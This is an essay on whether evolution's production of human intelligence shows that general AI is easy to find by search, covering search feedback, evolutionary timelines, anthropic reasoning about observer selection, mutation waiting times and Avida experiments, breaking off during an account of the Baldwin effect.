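# What Evolutionary Biology Implies About the Difficulty of Evolving General Intelligence by Search

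## Evolution as a search process, and the question it raises for artificial intelligence

Evolution by natural selection is the process in which populations of living things change over generations because some inherited variants leave more descendants than others. Selection favours variants that help their carriers in current conditions, regardless of what those variants may lead to a million years later. Over roughly four billion years, evolution produced a very large number of species from single-celled ancestors, including humans, who can do mathematics and build computers.

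Some people who forecast artificial intelligence (AI) treat this history as evidence of how hard AI will be to build. They think of evolution as a search, meaning any process that generates candidates, tests them and keeps some. They argue that because a blind search produced intelligence, intelligence cannot be very hard to find, and that the total trial and error in the history of life might be a rough upper limit on the effort engineers will need. Whether this argument works depends on how evolution searches and on how much luck went into the one result people can observe.

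### Generate, test, keep

In 1970 the biologist Richard Lewontin reduced natural selection to three conditions, which *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* (Arthur, 2026) takes as a starting point. Individuals in a population differ, the differences affect how well they survive and reproduce, and offspring resemble their parents. Together these conditions create a loop. Mutation (changes in DNA, often copying errors) and the reshuffling of genes in sexual reproduction generate new candidates, and life in a particular environment tests them. Those that survive and reproduce pass on their traits, and the loop repeats with their offspring.

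Without inheritance, the loop would still generate and test, but it would never accumulate anything. Arthur shows how much this matters with a combination lock, adapted from Richard Dawkins. The lock has 23 wheels of 26 letters each and opens on a single phrase. Someone who spins every wheel once a second, starting afresh each time, faces 26²³ combinations and should expect to wait about 10²⁵ years. If each wheel instead stays put once it shows the right letter, and the wheels have to come right in a fixed order, the expected wait drops to about 23 × 26 seconds, or ten minutes. If they can come right in any order, Arthur's formula gives about a minute and a half.

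Extra searchers are a poor substitute for this kind of memory. Arthur calculates that a billion random guesses should find a phrase of about 6 letters, and that a billion guessers making a billion guesses each should find one of only about 12. The memory also has to be fairly accurate, because if correct letters mutate too often, the search loses its gains as fast as it makes them and becomes random again.

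The lock makes the search easier in one respect, because it rewards every correct letter. Arthur illustrates this with a word puzzle in which the solver turns HEAD into TAIL one letter at a time. If any string of letters is allowed along the way, four changes are enough. If every intermediate has to be a real word, the solver needs five, going through HEAL, TEAL, TELL and TALL, and for other pairs of words there may be no path at all. Organisms face the stricter version, because every intermediate has to live and reproduce. Biologists picture this as a fitness landscape, in which similar genotypes (organisms' genetic make-ups) sit near each other and the height at each point shows reproductive success. The lock's landscape has one peak, and every correct letter leads upward. Nobody knows how closely the landscape between early animals and human brains resembles that, and natural selection,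 unlike the lock, has no target phrase.

### The feedback in three kinds of search

Engineers run searches too, and the most useful way to compare them with evolution is to ask what information comes back from each trial.

In natural selection, the feedback is the number of offspring an animal leaves. That number depends on thousands of genes, as well as weather, disease and accident, so one animal's total is not enough to tell which genes helped. Selection can separate the effect of one gene from the rest only statistically, over many individuals and many generations.

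An evolutionary algorithm is a computer program that imitates evolution. A programmer writes a scoring rule, called a fitness function, and the program scores a population of candidates, keeps the better ones, varies them and repeats. Each candidate receives a single score. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) describes a variety called evolution strategies, in which the program makes many slightly altered copies of a neural network, tests each one, and shifts the original toward an average of the alterations, weighted by how well each copy did. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (2025) describes this limited feedback as a practical advantage, because computers working in parallel need to exchange only the scores.

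Gradient training, the usual way to train neural networks, gets far more information from each trial than evolutionary search does. A neural network is a large mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters, and a loss function measures how wrong its outputs are. Backpropagation uses calculus to find the slope of the loss for every parameter at once, meaning how the loss would change if that parameter changed slightly. The computer then moves all the parameters a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. For a network with a billion parameters, one trial yields a billion slopes, while a trial of an evolved candidate yields one number.

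The contrast is real but slightly less sharp than it sounds. Otwinowski and LaMont (2019), in *Information-geometric optimization with natural selection*, describe mathematically how selection moves a population along a gradient of the fitness landscape. No individual computes a derivative, but the variants in the population sample the landscape. Arthur counts gradient training as a form of the same cumulative process, while conceding that its variation is biased toward improvement. Sometimes no gradient is available because nobody can easily calculate how performance depends on some part of the system. *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning* (2025) identifies this as the case where population methods have the advantage, since trying variants and comparing results still works.

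In both kinds of engineered search, a person chooses the test, as a score or a loss, whereas in nature the test is survival among other evolving organisms, so it changes as the population changes. Engineers therefore have richer feedback, but they have to find a test that rewards what they want, and for general intelligence that may be a large part of the work.

### General intelligence, and three separate questions

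General intelligence here means the ability to learn and solve problems across very different domains, and "human-level" means matching people across nearly all of them. Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024), in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, note that "intelligence" has no standard definition, and that some researchers who look for extraterrestrial life have used the building of radio telescopes as their criterion. The definition affects how many times intelligence counts as having evolved. Crows and octopuses use tools, so it evolved several times on a loose definition, but only one living species meets the telescope criterion.

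People often run together three questions about the origin of intelligence:

- How likely is evolution to produce it on one planet? The answer is a success rate per planet: the chance that evolution on one Earth-like planet, from a stated starting point, reaches human-level intelligence.
- How much computation did evolution spend getting there on Earth?
- How hard is it for engineers to build?

Answering one of these questions does little to answer the others. Suppose that only one in a million planets with animals produces human-level intelligence. The lucky planet need not have used more computation than an unlucky one of the same age, so Earth's total computation would not reflect how rare the outcome was. Engineers' search would also differ from evolution's, because they can use gradients, train a system on what people have already written, and aim at a goal, none of which natural selection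 could do. But Karnofsky warned in *Forecasting transformative AI*, a layperson's summary from about 2021 of a long technical forecast, that computing power might not be the bottleneck, because setting up enough tries at the key tasks could be prohibitively difficult.

### A short timeline

Two kinds of evidence date the events below. Fossils and chemical traces in rock show that something existed by a certain time. Molecular clocks, calibrated with fossils, convert genetic differences between living species into time, and often give older dates than fossils do.

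- Origin of life: at least 3.5 billion years ago, and probably a good deal earlier. Westall (2025), in *What the earliest evidence for life tells us about the early evolution*, reports abundant signs of life from 3.5 billion years ago and tenuous ones from 3.8–3.7 billion. Molecular clocks put the last universal common ancestor, from which everything now alive descends, at 4.33–4.09 billion.
- Oxygen-producing photosynthesis: 3.2–2.8 billion years ago on most of the geological evidence that Westall reviews, though some clocks give earlier dates. Mills and colleagues put the lasting rise of oxygen in the atmosphere no later than 2.4–2.2 billion.
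- Complex cells (eukaryotes, the kind with a nucleus that make up animals and plants): Kay, Spang and colleagues (2025), in *Dated gene duplications elucidate the evolutionary assembly of eukaryotes*, date their last common ancestor to 1.80–1.67 billion years ago, after an assembly process that began around 3 billion years ago. A critique, *Eukaryogenesis*, allows that the dates may well be right but objects that they rest on one type of analysis.
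- Animals: about 800–700 million years ago, according to Lole Durbin, Anttila and colleagues (2026), in *Re-evaluating molecular clock maximum age calibrations revives pre-Ediacaran divergence estimates for animals*. The oldest undisputed body fossils are only 574 million years old. Carlisle, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *Ediacaran origin and Ediacaran-Cambrian diversification of Metazoa*, favour a later start, which *The evolution of reproduction in Ediacaran–Cambrian metazoans* gives as 613–593 million.
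- Nervous systems: probably in the common ancestor of jellyfish-like animals and animals with a left and a right side. Those groups parted more than 650 million years ago according to *In vivo replication of a fully functional nerve net*. The clocks of Lole Durbin and colleagues centre on 745–709 million when they use fossil sites of 830–750 million years ago as the upper limit, and Carlisle and colleagues' dating would make it probably less than 600 million. Comb jellies have neurons too, and it is unclear whether these share the same origin, as *Early transitions in the evolution of cognition* notes.
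- The split between the lineages of birds and mammals: a median of 319 million years ago across 30 molecular studies. Long, Niedźwiedzki and colleagues (2025), in *Earliest amniote tracks recalibrate the timeline of tetrapod evolution*, think this is too late. They describe clawed footprints from Australia, 359–354 million years old, that imply a split at about that time or before.
- The human–chimpanzee split: 6.3–5.5 million years ago, from the comparison in *Complete sequencing of ape genomes*.
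- *Homo sapiens*: the first fossils that arguably resemble the species date from 300,000–243,000 years ago, as *Pan-African model explains Homo sapiens genetic and morphological evolution* reports. The last ancestor shared with Neanderthals lived earlier, around 765,000–550,000 years ago according to *Early hominins from Morocco basal to the Homo sapiens lineage*.
- The end of habitability: Mills and colleagues expect all life to end 1.0 ± 0.5 billion years from now, as the Sun brightens. Recent climate models are more generous even to land plants. *Substantial extension of the lifetime of the terrestrial biosphere* (2024) gives them up to 1.6–1.86 billion years, and *Maximum Lifetime of the Vegetative Biosphere* (2026) up to about 1.8 billion. This date feeds into arguments about hard steps, transitions so improbable that their expected waiting time exceeds the time the planet stays habitable.

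By any of these dates, life went without neurons for at least about four fifths of its history. The time since humans and chimpanzees split is roughly 1 percent of the time since neurons appeared. So a success rate per planet means little without a stated starting point. The chance of getting from an ape to a human could be high even if the chance of getting from chemistry to an ape is tiny.

### Counting computation

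Forecasters measure computation in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. FLOP is used for the total number of operations, and FLOP/s for the number performed per second.

The totals are so large that people write them as powers of ten. A computer that performs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s does 10²⁰ FLOP in 10⁵ seconds, a little over a day, because multiplying powers of ten means adding their exponents. A thousand such computers do 10²³ FLOP in the same time, which is three orders of magnitude, or factors of ten, more. A single one would need about three years to do as much.

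Nerve cells do not perform floating-point operations (FLOP), so a FLOP figure for a brain, or for evolution, estimates what a computer would need to do comparable work. One such figure, which forecasters call the evolution anchor, sets the computation needed to build advanced AI equal to the computation done by all nervous systems over evolutionary history.

### Why forecasters care about luck

If evolution reaches human-level intelligence on most planets that start out like Earth, then Earth's history is a typical run, and engineers can use the amount of computation in it to estimate roughly how much a blind search needs. They could hardly do worse than evolution if they recreated the conditions, and they might do much better. Karnofsky similarly argued that whatever is special about human brains, someone able to re-run the whole history of natural selection should be able to find it again.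 He considered the resulting estimate very conservative because machine learning can progress much faster than natural selection's trial and error.

Suppose evolution produces general intelligence on only one planet in a million. A single re-run would almost certainly fail. Evolving general intelligence by the same method would be expected to take about a million runs, and so about a million times the computation in Earth's history. Engineers might still find a method that needs far less computation, so a low success rate would not show that AI is hard to build. But the computation evolution used on Earth would no longer be an upper bound on the computation needed.

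Evolution's success on Earth doesn't show whether the search for intelligence was easy or lucky. Anyone who asks the question must have evolved on a planet where the search succeeded, however rare such planets are. This bias is called an observation selection effect. To tell an easy search from a lucky one, forecasters need evidence beyond human existence, such as how often other lineages independently evolved complex cognition.

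## The argument from human evolution and the problem of observer selection

By the 1970s, people were already using evolution to argue that AI was within reach. In *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, the computer scientist Moravec (1976) argued that evolution and engineering work under much the same constraints. Both try many possibilities and keep the best. The effort needed to find the best way to assemble many parts at once grows exponentially with the number of parts, so both build small assemblies first and then combine them. Moravec concluded that anything too hard for human technology to build is unlikely to occur in nature, and that if nature has produced something, designing an equally good one is "not an impossibly difficult task". Birds, bats and insects had shown that heavier-than-air flight was possible long before people built aircraft, and he thought intelligent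 animals likewise showed that intelligent machines were possible. He thought engineers mainly lacked processing power, because the computers of the time were about a million times too slow.

An example from nature shows that something is possible, but not that anyone knows how to build it. *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976) objects on these grounds that there was no guarantee the AI ideas of the time would produce human-level intelligence, even with a thousand times the computing power Moravec considered necessary.

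In *The Singularity*, the philosopher Chalmers (2010) gives evolution as one reason to expect AI at least as intelligent as an average human "before long", meaning within centuries. He argues that evolution produced human intelligence mechanically and without miracles, and that if evolution can do that, people can probably produce human-level AI before long. Moravec had pointed to several intelligent lineages, including octopuses and crows, but Chalmers's premise mentions only humans. This makes his argument more vulnerable to observer selection, because humans are the one intelligent species that the people making the argument were bound to observe.

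### Two versions of the argument

Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, pulled apart two arguments that this reasoning tends to blend. They named one the argument from problem difficulty. In paraphrase, it runs:

1. Evolution produced human intelligence.
2. If evolution produced human intelligence, then doing so is "non-hard" for evolution.
3. If it is non-hard for evolution, then building human-level AI is not extremely difficult for engineers.
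4. If it is not extremely difficult for engineers, they will probably do it before too long.

The first premise is well established, and Shulman and Bostrom are willing to grant the fourth. The third needs support from outside biology, because evolution's record contains no information about how good engineers are. Shulman's slides for a talk, *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?*, list fire, supersonic flight and nuclear fission as things that are hard for evolution and fairly easy for a modern civilization. Evolution has huge populations and many generations, while people have theory and foresight but less time. Someone with enough faith in AI researchers wouldn't need the evolutionary argument, since she would expect them to solve even problems that were too hard for evolution. The argument matters most to people with moderate confidence in engineers.

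The other version, the argument from evolutionary algorithms, keeps the first two premises and replaces the rest with the claim that people will soon be able to run evolutionary algorithms with as much cumulative optimization as natural selection carried out in the human past. If so, they could get comparable results, including human-level intelligence, without understanding how intelligence works. This version depends on computing power. Shulman and Bostrom judged that the necessary power would stay out of reach even after another century of steady hardware progress, unless more efficient search enormously reduced the amount required.

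Both versions depend on the second premise. If it is false, the argument from problem difficulty no longer gives a reason for optimism, and the approach in the argument from evolutionary algorithms would require enough computation to simulate many planets' histories instead of one.

### What every evolved observer sees

To test the second premise, Shulman and Bostrom describe two scenarios. In Non-hard Intelligence, a smooth path of small improvements leads from the simplest nervous systems to human-level brains, and human-level intelligence evolves on most planets with life. In Hard Intelligence, workable designs are rare, no smooth path leads to them, and human-level intelligence evolves on only 1 in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life.

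Because of the observation selection effect, every civilization that evolves will find that evolution produced it, whether that was easy or extremely hard. So the fact that evolution produced us doesn't by itself show that this was not very hard.

Observer selection does not cause this problem for most traits. Shulman contrasts intelligence with sonar. If sonar were extremely hard to evolve, people should not expect to find it on Earth, so its presence in bats is evidence that it isn't. The same argument is suspect when applied to intelligence, even though it sounds just as sensible, because intelligent creatures will always find intelligence on their own planet, however hard it is to evolve.

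### Two rules for reasoning from one's own existence

Philosophers disagree about how much a person can infer from their own existence, and two rules dominate the discussion. The self-sampling assumption (SSA) is that people should reason as if they were a random sample from all the observers in their reference class, a chosen group such as humans or evolved intelligent beings. The self-indication assumption (SIA) is that, other things being equal, people should treat their own existence as a reason to favour hypotheses on which many observers exist. Following Shulman and Bostrom, "SIA" here means the two rules together.

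The rules lead to different answers in a thought experiment that Shulman and Bostrom call God's Coin Toss. God tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he creates ten people, each alone in a numbered room, and if it lands tails, he creates a thousand. They all know the set-up but cannot see or talk to one another. One of them, Ann, discovers that her room is among the first ten. How likely should she think it is that the coin landed heads?

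Suppose Ann uses SSA, with everyone God creates as her reference class. Before she looks at her room number, she considers heads and tails equally likely. If the coin fell heads, the chance that a randomly chosen person has a room between 1 and 10 is 1. If it fell tails, the chance is 10 in 1,000, or 1/100. To update on her room number, Ann uses Bayes' theorem and multiplies her starting odds by the ratio of these two chances. Even odds become 100 to 1 in favour of heads, a probability of 100/101.

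If Ann uses SIA, she considers tails a hundred times as likely as heads before she looks at her room number, because tails creates a hundred times as many people who might be her. The room number then favours heads by a factor of a hundred, as before. The two factors cancel and she ends up with even odds, which fits the fact that ten people occupy the first ten rooms whichever way the coin lands.

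Awkwardly, SSA's answer can change with the reference class. If Ann's class contains only people who have learned that they are in one of the first ten rooms, SSA gives even odds too. Under SIA the choice of class doesn't matter, because the extra observers in a wider class raise the probability exactly as much as making Ann's situation less typical lowers it.

Shulman's slides give an example that makes SIA look natural. A radio show tosses a coin and phones one random number from the directory if it lands heads, or a hundred if it lands tails. Anyone who gets a call should think tails a hundred times as likely as heads. Nobody disputes this, because the people in the directory exist whether or not they get a call. SIA treats existing like getting the call. That is legitimate depending on whether it makes sense to think of possible people as names in a directory, waiting to exist.

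### What SIA does to the hard hypothesis, and what it costs

Under SSA, with evolved intelligent beings as the reference class, all observers find that intelligence evolved on their planet, whether Hard or Non-hard Intelligence is true. This observation is equally likely under both hypotheses, so it doesn't change the odds between them.

SIA multiplies the odds in favor of Non-hard Intelligence by about 10¹⁰⁰⁰, because that hypothesis would produce about that many times as many observers like us. Shulman and Bostrom point out that even if all the other evidence made Hard Intelligence a trillion trillion times as probable as Non-hard Intelligence, a user of SIA should still be willing to bet ten billion dollars against a cent that intelligence is not that hard to evolve.

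SIA favors hypotheses on which more observers see what we see, which doesn't mean it favors intelligence being as easy as possible to evolve. Humans appeared about 4.5 billion years after the Earth formed and find no trace of aliens. If intelligence arose quickly everywhere, few civilizations would be as late as ours, and an older one might have colonized the Earth before humans could evolve. Shulman and Bostrom argue that these observations mostly don't lead SIA to favor intelligence being rare, because civilizations could also be common and fail to spread, perhaps because interstellar travel is impossible or because they destroy themselves. Even if someone initially gives such explanations a probability of only 0.1 percent, SIA makes them far more probable than the hypothesis that intelligence is extremely rare.

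The same multiplication applies to a person's other beliefs. Shulman and Bostrom note that anyone who gives any positive probability to a world with infinitely many observers like us must, after applying SIA, be certain that the world is like that. SIA can also turn a slight suspicion that we live in a computer simulation into extreme confidence, since simulated people could vastly outnumber the rest. Philosophers call this the presumptuous philosopher problem, in which someone who has looked at no data becomes nearly certain about the size of the universe's population. *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* (2026) applies SIA to whole universes, where it counts against those whose physical parameters inhibit complex life.

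Shulman calls the case from SIA "almost an a priori argument", and I think that is the main reason to be wary of relying on it here. A forecaster who accepts SIA needs almost no evolutionary biology to conclude that intelligence is not extremely hard to evolve. SSA has problems too. Besides the difficulty over reference classes, it leads to the Doomsday argument, in which people infer from their place in the order of human births, around the fifty-billionth, that the total number of humans who will ever live is probably not vastly larger. Several philosophers developed SIA to escape that conclusion.

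### The evidence that is left under SSA

Under SSA, human existence alone doesn't support the premise, but other facts can. Shulman and Bostrom use echolocation, the animal version of sonar, as an example. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that echolocation exists on 1 percent of planets with observers like us or on all of them. Finding it on Earth is a hundred times as likely under the second hypothesis, so she should now consider that hypothesis a hundred times as probable as the other. The arithmetic is the same as in Ann's case. The update works because humans don't descend from echolocating animals and could have evolved on a planet without any.

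The result concerns only how easily echolocation evolves once a planet already has whatever observers require, such as complex cells and animals. Any of those earlier steps could still have been a fluke. The result also assumes that someone picked the trait before looking at what had evolved on Earth. Earth has millions of species, and some of their stranger features may well be rare accidents, so a trait chosen because it is remarkable is weaker evidence.

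Shulman and Bostrom identify three kinds of evidence that can still bear on the question under SSA:

- Traits outside the human line of descent. Observers have to find that their own ancestors became intelligent, but nothing requires them to find clever octopuses or crows as well.
- Timing. Observers have to find that intelligence arose while their planet was habitable, but not that it arose early or late in that period. The physicist Brandon Carter built a model of hard steps on this.
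- Direct biological data about how a particular step happens. An experiment on living cells can fail in front of the people running it, which the origin of their own species could not.

On this evidence, they concluded that SIA strongly supports the premise that human-level intelligence was not exceedingly hard to evolve. SSA gives a mixed picture and "perhaps moderate support", chiefly because several lineages with simple nervous systems independently became fairly clever, and because timing models suggest that recent evolutionary history included few, if any, very improbable steps. They concluded that selection effects do not severely weaken the evolutionary argument. But under SSA, the data remained consistent with intelligence being extremely hard to evolve, and they doubted that the version of the argument based on evolutionary algorithms could overcome its computing requirements.

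That verdict seems about right to me, though its SSA half is supported mainly for the stretch from early nervous systems to clever animals. The support is much weaker for the steps before that and for the last step, from clever animals to people.

### Is life on Earth "old evidence"?

Everything so far assumes that under SSA our existence does not change the odds. In 1983, Carter put this idea in Bayesian form for the origin of life. Life on Earth exists whether the origin of life is generally easy or generally hard, so the evidence has probability 1 under both hypotheses, and updating on it does not change their odds.

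Whitmire (2022), in *Abiogenesis*, thinks Carter made a mistake that philosophers call the problem of old evidence. Once a fact is known, its probability is 1 on any hypothesis, so if we used that figure, no known fact could support one hypothesis over another. Suppose a coin is either fair or has heads on both sides, and it has landed heads three times. To learn from this result, we should use the probabilities from before the tosses, when three heads had a probability of 1/8 with the fair coin and 1 with the two-headed coin. If both coins were equally likely to begin with, the probability that the coin is fair drops to 1/9. Whitmire wants to treat life the same way, by asking how likely it was to appear on a lifeless Earth.

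His closest analogy is human conception. Suppose a couple has an 85 percent chance of conceiving in a year without contraception and a 1 percent chance with it. If they were equally likely to have used contraception or not, and they conceived a child, the probability that they used none is about 99 percent, which seems the sensible answer. But the child could reason, as Carter did, that she has learned nothing about whether her parents used contraception, because she exists either way.

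Whitmire estimates how likely it is that life originates easily by comparing two timescales. The typical waiting time for life depends on chemistry, while the time a planet stays habitable depends mainly on its star. Unrelated timescales are seldom similar. For example, of about 3,000 known radioactive half-lives, only 38 lie within a factor of ten of one year. So life should typically take either much less time than the habitable period or much more. The 2022 paper used this to set the starting probability of easy origins close to 1, which more or less assumed the conclusion. Whitmire (2025), in *The Abiogenesis Timescale*, corrected the error by using the timescales to estimate how likely life on Earth was beforehand, which is close to 1 if origins are easy and less than 1/10 if they are hard. With equal starting probabilities, the probability that origins are easy is then above 0.91.

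I don't think this refutes Carter. Someone can watch a coin land tails, but nobody can observe that her own planet has no life. Carter's figure of 1 comes from that fact, not from when anyone learned that Earth has life. Even before life existed anywhere, it was certain that any future observers would find life on their own planet, however rare life turned out to be, though it was uncertain whether life would appear on this particular planet. Whitmire treats the lifeless Earth as typical of its class, but we single out this planet only because we evolved here. Similarly, someone who interviews only lottery winners can't infer the odds of winning from the fact that everyone she meets has won.

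The conception analogy is harder to dismiss, since the child couldn't have observed her own absence either. But it relies on a world that contains both couples who use contraception and couples who don't. If half of couples use it, about 99 percent of children have parents who don't, and a randomly chosen child should bet that hers don't. SSA gives the same answer. The origin of life is different because the hypotheses concern all Earth-like planets at once. The equivalent question is whether conception is easy or hard for humans in general, which is how Whitmire's later paper poses it. If conception were hard for everyone, there would be fewer people, but all of them would still have been conceived. A person can count her existence as evidence against living in such a world only if she thinks she might easily not have existed, which is the idea behind SIA.

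Whitmire's update is the same one that follows from SIA. If life is ten times as likely per planet, there are ten times as many observers, all else equal. Whitmire mentions SIA as a further reason to favour easy origins, while noting that it is controversial, but using both would count the same evidence twice. His modest factor of ten also depends on defining "hard" as a chance just below 1/10. If "hard" instead meant 1 in 10¹⁰⁰⁰, the same method would yield the overwhelming certainty that makes people uneasy about SIA. Balbi and Lingam (2023), in *Beyond Mediocrity*, found that the existence of life on Earth only weakly limits how improbable its origin can be, and that the answer depends strongly on the choice of starting probabilities.

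*Implications of the Pessimistic Lower Limit on the Drake Equation* (Baak and Snoek, 2026) builds on Whitmire's argument. The Drake equation estimates how many civilizations are sending out detectable signals by multiplying a series of factors, such as the share of planets where life emerges. Baak and Snoek insist on counting humanity among these civilizations. If a theory predicts an average of *n* such civilizations in the observable universe, the chance of at least one is 1 − e⁻ⁿ. That chance is below 5 percent when *n* is below 0.051, so they reject any theory with an *n* that low at 95 percent confidence. They acknowledge that the old-evidence premise is disputed.

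Baak and Snoek's limit depends less on that premise than they suggest, because it requires only that a civilization exist somewhere in the observable universe, not on Earth in particular. A follower of Carter can agree that our existence counts against theories on which there would probably be no observers at all. But if the universe extends far beyond what we can see, civilizations could be very rare and still exist somewhere, and each would find itself in the middle of its own observable region. The selection effect would then apply to observable regions as it does to planets. The limit is also very low. Spread over the 2 × 10²² stars they assume, 0.051 civilizations is about one for every 4 × 10²³ stars.

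Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, reach a similar limit from first principles, without the boundary. They imagine a reasoner, Alice, who takes into account everything she knows about herself, down to her childhood memories. Her evidence has two parts: someone exactly like her exists, and she is the one doing the reasoning. If the universe contains *M* observers, the chance that one of them matches Alice is proportional to *M*, and the chance that she is the one picked out from among them is 1/*M*. Multiply the two and *M* cancels. All that remains is the chance that there is at least one observer anywhere. With *N* suitable planets, and a chance *p* that observers arise on each, this is

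1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ

which is close to 1 as long as *p* is well above 1/*N*. Our existence therefore rules out only those hypotheses on which observers were unlikely to arise anywhere.

The cancellation depends on including the second part of the evidence, which a defender of SIA could refuse to do. Brewer and colleagues show that without it, if Alice starts from a prior that spreads belief evenly over orders of magnitude, she becomes 99.9 percent sure that life arises on more than one suitable planet in a thousand. She could reach this conclusion in a prison cell without ever having seen the sky. They find that unacceptable, and I agree, but this is a judgement about which conclusions are tolerable, and people who accept SIA already tolerate conclusions of this kind. Brewer and colleagues also argue that the choice of reference class makes no real difference as long as the class is large enough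 for the question, though they leave a formal treatment for later.

If they are right, Carter's position needs only a small amendment. Suppose the universe contains 10²² suitable planets. Hard Intelligence, with a success rate of 1 in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ per planet, is then ruled out, because nobody would be here. But success rates of one in two and one in a billion fit our existence equally well, and the difference would matter a great deal to an engineer who planned to re-run evolution.

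## How natural selection searches and what limits its speed

Anyone planning to re-run evolution would want to know how long selection takes to find a target and why some targets are harder to find than others. The simplest target is a single helpful mutation, and population genetics has a short formula for how long finding one takes.

### Waiting for one mutation, and for two

Haploid organisms, such as bacteria, carry one copy of their genome. In a population of *N* such organisms, a particular mutation arises in each newborn with probability *u*, so it appears about *Nu* times per generation. Organisms with the mutation leave 1 + *s* offspring on average for every one that the others leave.

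Most new mutants leave no lasting line of descendants, because a single organism can easily die by accident, however good its genes are. Let *p* be the chance that a new mutant's line survives. If the number of offspring varies at random around its average (a Poisson distribution), the number of offspring that found surviving lines averages (1 + *s*)*p*. The whole line dies out when that number is zero, so

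1 − *p* = e⁻⁽¹⁺ˢ⁾ᵖ

When *s* and *p* are small, the right-hand side is close to 1 − (1 + *s*)*p* + *p*²/2, and solving for *p* gives about 2*s*. *Predictable properties of fitness landscapes induced by adaptational tradeoffs* uses the formula 1 − e⁻²ˢ, which is also about 2*s* when *s* is small. A mutation with a 1 percent advantage therefore dies out about 98 times in 100.

Multiplying the two results gives 2*Nus*, the rate per generation at which the mutation arises and then spreads. With a population of 10⁶, a mutation rate of 10⁻⁹ and an advantage of 0.01, the rate is 2 × 10⁻⁵, or once in about 50,000 generations. That is roughly two years for bacteria that divide every 20 minutes, and 50,000 years for an animal that breeds once a year. The successful mutant's descendants then need about 3,000 generations to take over the population. That time grows only with the logarithm of *N*, and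 *Evolution in the weak-mutation limit* ignores it because it is short compared with the wait for a successful mutation.

If a trait needs two mutations that are useless apart, and both must arise in the same newborn, the chance per birth is *u*², or 10⁻¹⁸. A population of a million should then see the pair about once in 10¹² generations. Since 98 in 100 of these double mutants would die out too, the wait for one that spreads is 5 × 10¹³ generations. If each mutation had raised fitness by 1 percent by itself, both would have spread in less than 100,000 generations.

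The two mutations don't have to arise together, so this contrast is too stark. Descendants of an organism with the first mutation can survive for a while in small numbers, and one of them may acquire the second. Biologists call this process stochastic tunnelling, and *Evolution as fitness landscape navigation* (Srivastava, Bank and colleagues, 2026) reviews the research on it. If the first mutation is harmless, the same kind of calculation as above gives a wait of about 80 million generations. If it reduces its carriers' offspring by 1 percent, the wait is about 250 billion. So evolution can cross gaps of two mutations, but even when the first is harmless, this takes roughly a thousand times as long as two steps that are each useful.

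The formula also gives the wait for only one particular mutation, when in practice many different mutations might help, and it treats mutations one at a time. In a large population without sex, several helpful mutations spread at once and compete, so doubling the population no longer doubles the rate of adaptation. Sex can bring these mutations together in one genome, but Srivastava and colleagues explain that once a population sits on a fitness peak, sex also breaks up the rare combinations that could lead off it. Selection also does not tune its own search very well. In the digital populations of *Natural Selection Fails to Optimize Mutation Rates for Long-Term Adaptation*, mutation rates on rugged landscapes typically evolved to a low value that was not the best for long-term progress, whereas an engineer could set a better one.

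Real landscapes contain gaps. Srivastava and colleagues describe an experiment on five mutations that together make a bacterial enzyme far more effective at resisting an antibiotic. The experimenters built all 32 combinations and found that only 18 of the 120 possible orders in which the mutations could arise increased resistance at every step. More recent experiments have measured hundreds of thousands of variants and found some landscapes with many peaks where the high ones can still be reached from most starting points. Biologists have mapped too few landscapes to say how typical these are, and none covers anything like a brain.

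### Rewards along the way

Lenski, Ofria and colleagues (2003), in *The evolutionary origin of complex features*, tested how much it matters whether the intermediate steps are useful. They used Avida, a software environment in which small computer programs copy themselves, mutate and compete for processing time. Each population began with 3,600 copies of a 50-instruction program that could only copy itself. A program that read in 32-bit strings and output the correct answer to a logic problem received more processing time and so left more copies.

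The hardest problem was a function called EQU, which compares two strings and marks every position where they match. The programs had only one logic instruction, NAND, which gives 0 if both inputs are 1 and 1 otherwise. EQU takes at least five NANDs, coordinated with instructions that move the data around. The shortest program the researchers could write for it by hand had 19 instructions.

In 50 populations, the researchers rewarded eight simpler functions as well as EQU, with larger rewards for the harder ones. EQU evolved in 23 of these populations. In another 50 populations they rewarded only EQU, and it evolved in none. The second group tested more genotypes, 21.5 million on average against 12.2 million, because its programs were smaller and reproduced faster. The simpler rewards therefore made a very large difference, but the experiment doesn't show that EQU was impossible without them,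 since zero successes in 50 is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 6 percent.

No particular simpler function was necessary for EQU to evolve. When the researchers withheld rewards for one or two of the simpler functions, in every possible combination, EQU still evolved in 124 of 360 populations. The successful lines took between 51 and 721 mutational steps, although 16 mutations would have been enough in principle. Some of these steps reduced fitness. In one population, the mutation just before EQU appeared disabled a simpler function and cut the program's fitness by more than half. When the researchers reversed that mutation, EQU disappeared. They found the same dependence on a harmful mutation in three of the 23 successful populations.

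In Avida, researchers chose a function, EQU, that could be built from simpler useful ones, and designed a graded series of rewards that led towards it. An obvious objection is that this biased the result. Lenski and colleagues reply that evolutionary theory requires complex functions to build on simpler useful ones. That defends the theory well, but forecasters still need to know whether ordinary life on Earth rewards each partial version of general intelligence. The answer depends on ecology, so experiments with logic functions can't provide it.

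### How learning can guide evolution

An animal that learns can partly make up for missing intermediate rewards. Biologists call this the Baldwin effect, after James Mark Baldwin, who proposed it in 1896. In *How Learning Can Guide Evolution*, Hinton and Nowlan (1987) built a deliberately extreme model to show how large the effect can be.

A brain with 20 possible connections, each either present or absent, has 2²⁰, or about a million, possible wiring patterns. If only one pattern helps the organism, 19 correct connections are no better than none, so selection has nothing to favor until some organism gets all 20 right by chance.

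Hinton and Nowlan assigned one gene to each connection and gave each gene three possible forms. A gene marked 1 includes the connection, one marked 0 leaves it out, and one marked ? installs a switch. On each trial during its life, the organism sets all its switches at random, and it keeps the settings if they produce the good pattern.

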